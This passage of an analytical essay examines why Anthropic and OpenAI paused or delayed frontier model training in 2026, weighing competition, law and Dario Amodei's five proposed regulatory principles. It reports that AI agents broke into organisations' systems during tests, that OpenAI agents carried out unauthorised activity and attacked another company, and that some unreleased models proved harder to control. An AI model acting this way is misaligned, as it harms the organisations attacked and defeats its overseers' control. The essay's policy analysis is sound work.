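Anthropic had also paused some of its training environments and halted external cyber evaluations for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests, so incidents probably influenced that decision too.

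The November delay was different, because the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his essay of 30 November, in which he called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, to allow more time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, while smaller-scale research continued. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

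Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. It also points out that the company listed its shares on Nasdaq 11 days before the essay and released new models 10 days before the listing. The delay is hard to check, but it probably wasn't invented. According to the same post, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors in its October share prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal trouble.

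### Why the companies held back

The one-round game predicts that neither company would have done any of this. The most obvious explanation for OpenAI's pauses in August and September is that accidents had become expensive for OpenAI itself. Its agents had attacked another company, and by October it had told more than 100 organisations about its agents' unauthorised activity. Continuing without better controls could have led to more damage, lawsuits and lost customers, whatever Anthropic or Google did.

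The law may have added to the pressure. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, and the European Commission had gained its enforcement powers 16 days before OpenAI announced the two-week pause. But OpenAI did not give legal exposure as a reason for the pause, and the Hugging Face incident is enough to explain it.

The Seoul summit also does not explain why OpenAI had a framework for Astra to test, because that framework dates from December 2023 and, like Anthropic's, predates the summit. The commitments may have made it more embarrassing for the companies to ignore their frameworks, but they would very probably have had them anyway.

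Anthropic's conduct in 2026 is harder to reconcile with its February argument. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. That delay began in the same month that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. In November it delayed another model in what Amodei described as a close race.

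The two positions are compatible, since a company can accept a pause it is free to end and still refuse to commit to one of unknown length. But the delays weaken the claim that competition makes it impractical for one company to slow down alone. They suggest that Anthropic could at least have promised pauses of a few weeks or months. Anthropic also had a lead when it delayed Mythos, and under its new policy it still promises to wait in that situation.

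### Calls to slow everyone down

Amodei's essay was the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay in which he had called for independent evaluators inside companies, coordination within the industry and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

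The calls became more urgent in November. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some unreleased models were harder to control in tests and might never be released, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). The companies were debating whether to keep future models in-house or stop training more advanced ones, but had not announced a general halt. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for a limit on the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them.

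Amodei thinks that a complete halt is neither realistic nor desirable, Mynavi News reports. He asked instead for a law covering companies at or near the frontier, with five principles:

1. Companies must assess risks before they train a new frontier model, use it internally or release it, and must disclose serious incidents.
2. A government body or licensed outsiders must test and audit models, and officials may block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
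3. Independent evaluators must have nearly the same access as employees.
4. After a large advance in capability, companies must wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next generation.
5. Models at certain levels of capability must meet matching standards of safety and security, or officials may stop their training or deployment.

Several of these principles would change the numbers in the game. Evaluators with employee-like access would make breaches much easier to detect, which would raise q. The power to block a release would work like a very large F, because the developer would lose everything it hoped to gain by going first. Amodei also wants to keep existing liability law, so that a careless developer pays for damage to others even if it followed the AI rules. The developer would then bear some of the accident costs that Larkfield ignores.

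The waiting period best illustrates the competitive problem. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait on its own, during which it will not use a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. It is asking for a law that would make every developer wait four to six times as long. We should expect a developer with competitors to accept a much longer delay if its rivals must accept it too.

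In June, Anthropic offered to slow down only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". Within the United States, a law would remove the excuse that a rival has not slowed down. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Amodei considers voluntary measures by individual companies insufficient and thinks only a law could ensure that all of them comply.

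An American law would not bind Chinese developers, whose models Amodei places at most 6 to 12 months behind. A single wait of 60 to 90 days would equal between a sixth and a half of that lead. Some other work would continue during the wait, so the real loss would probably be smaller, but opponents who cite the race with China will not be reassured. The American companies also do not fully agree on what to limit. Hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

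Anthropic now plans to start pretraining its next model in January 2027. It has said it will wait longer if its security and alignment are not good enough by then. No law sets the standard it must meet, and its rivals will have to trust what it says about the date.
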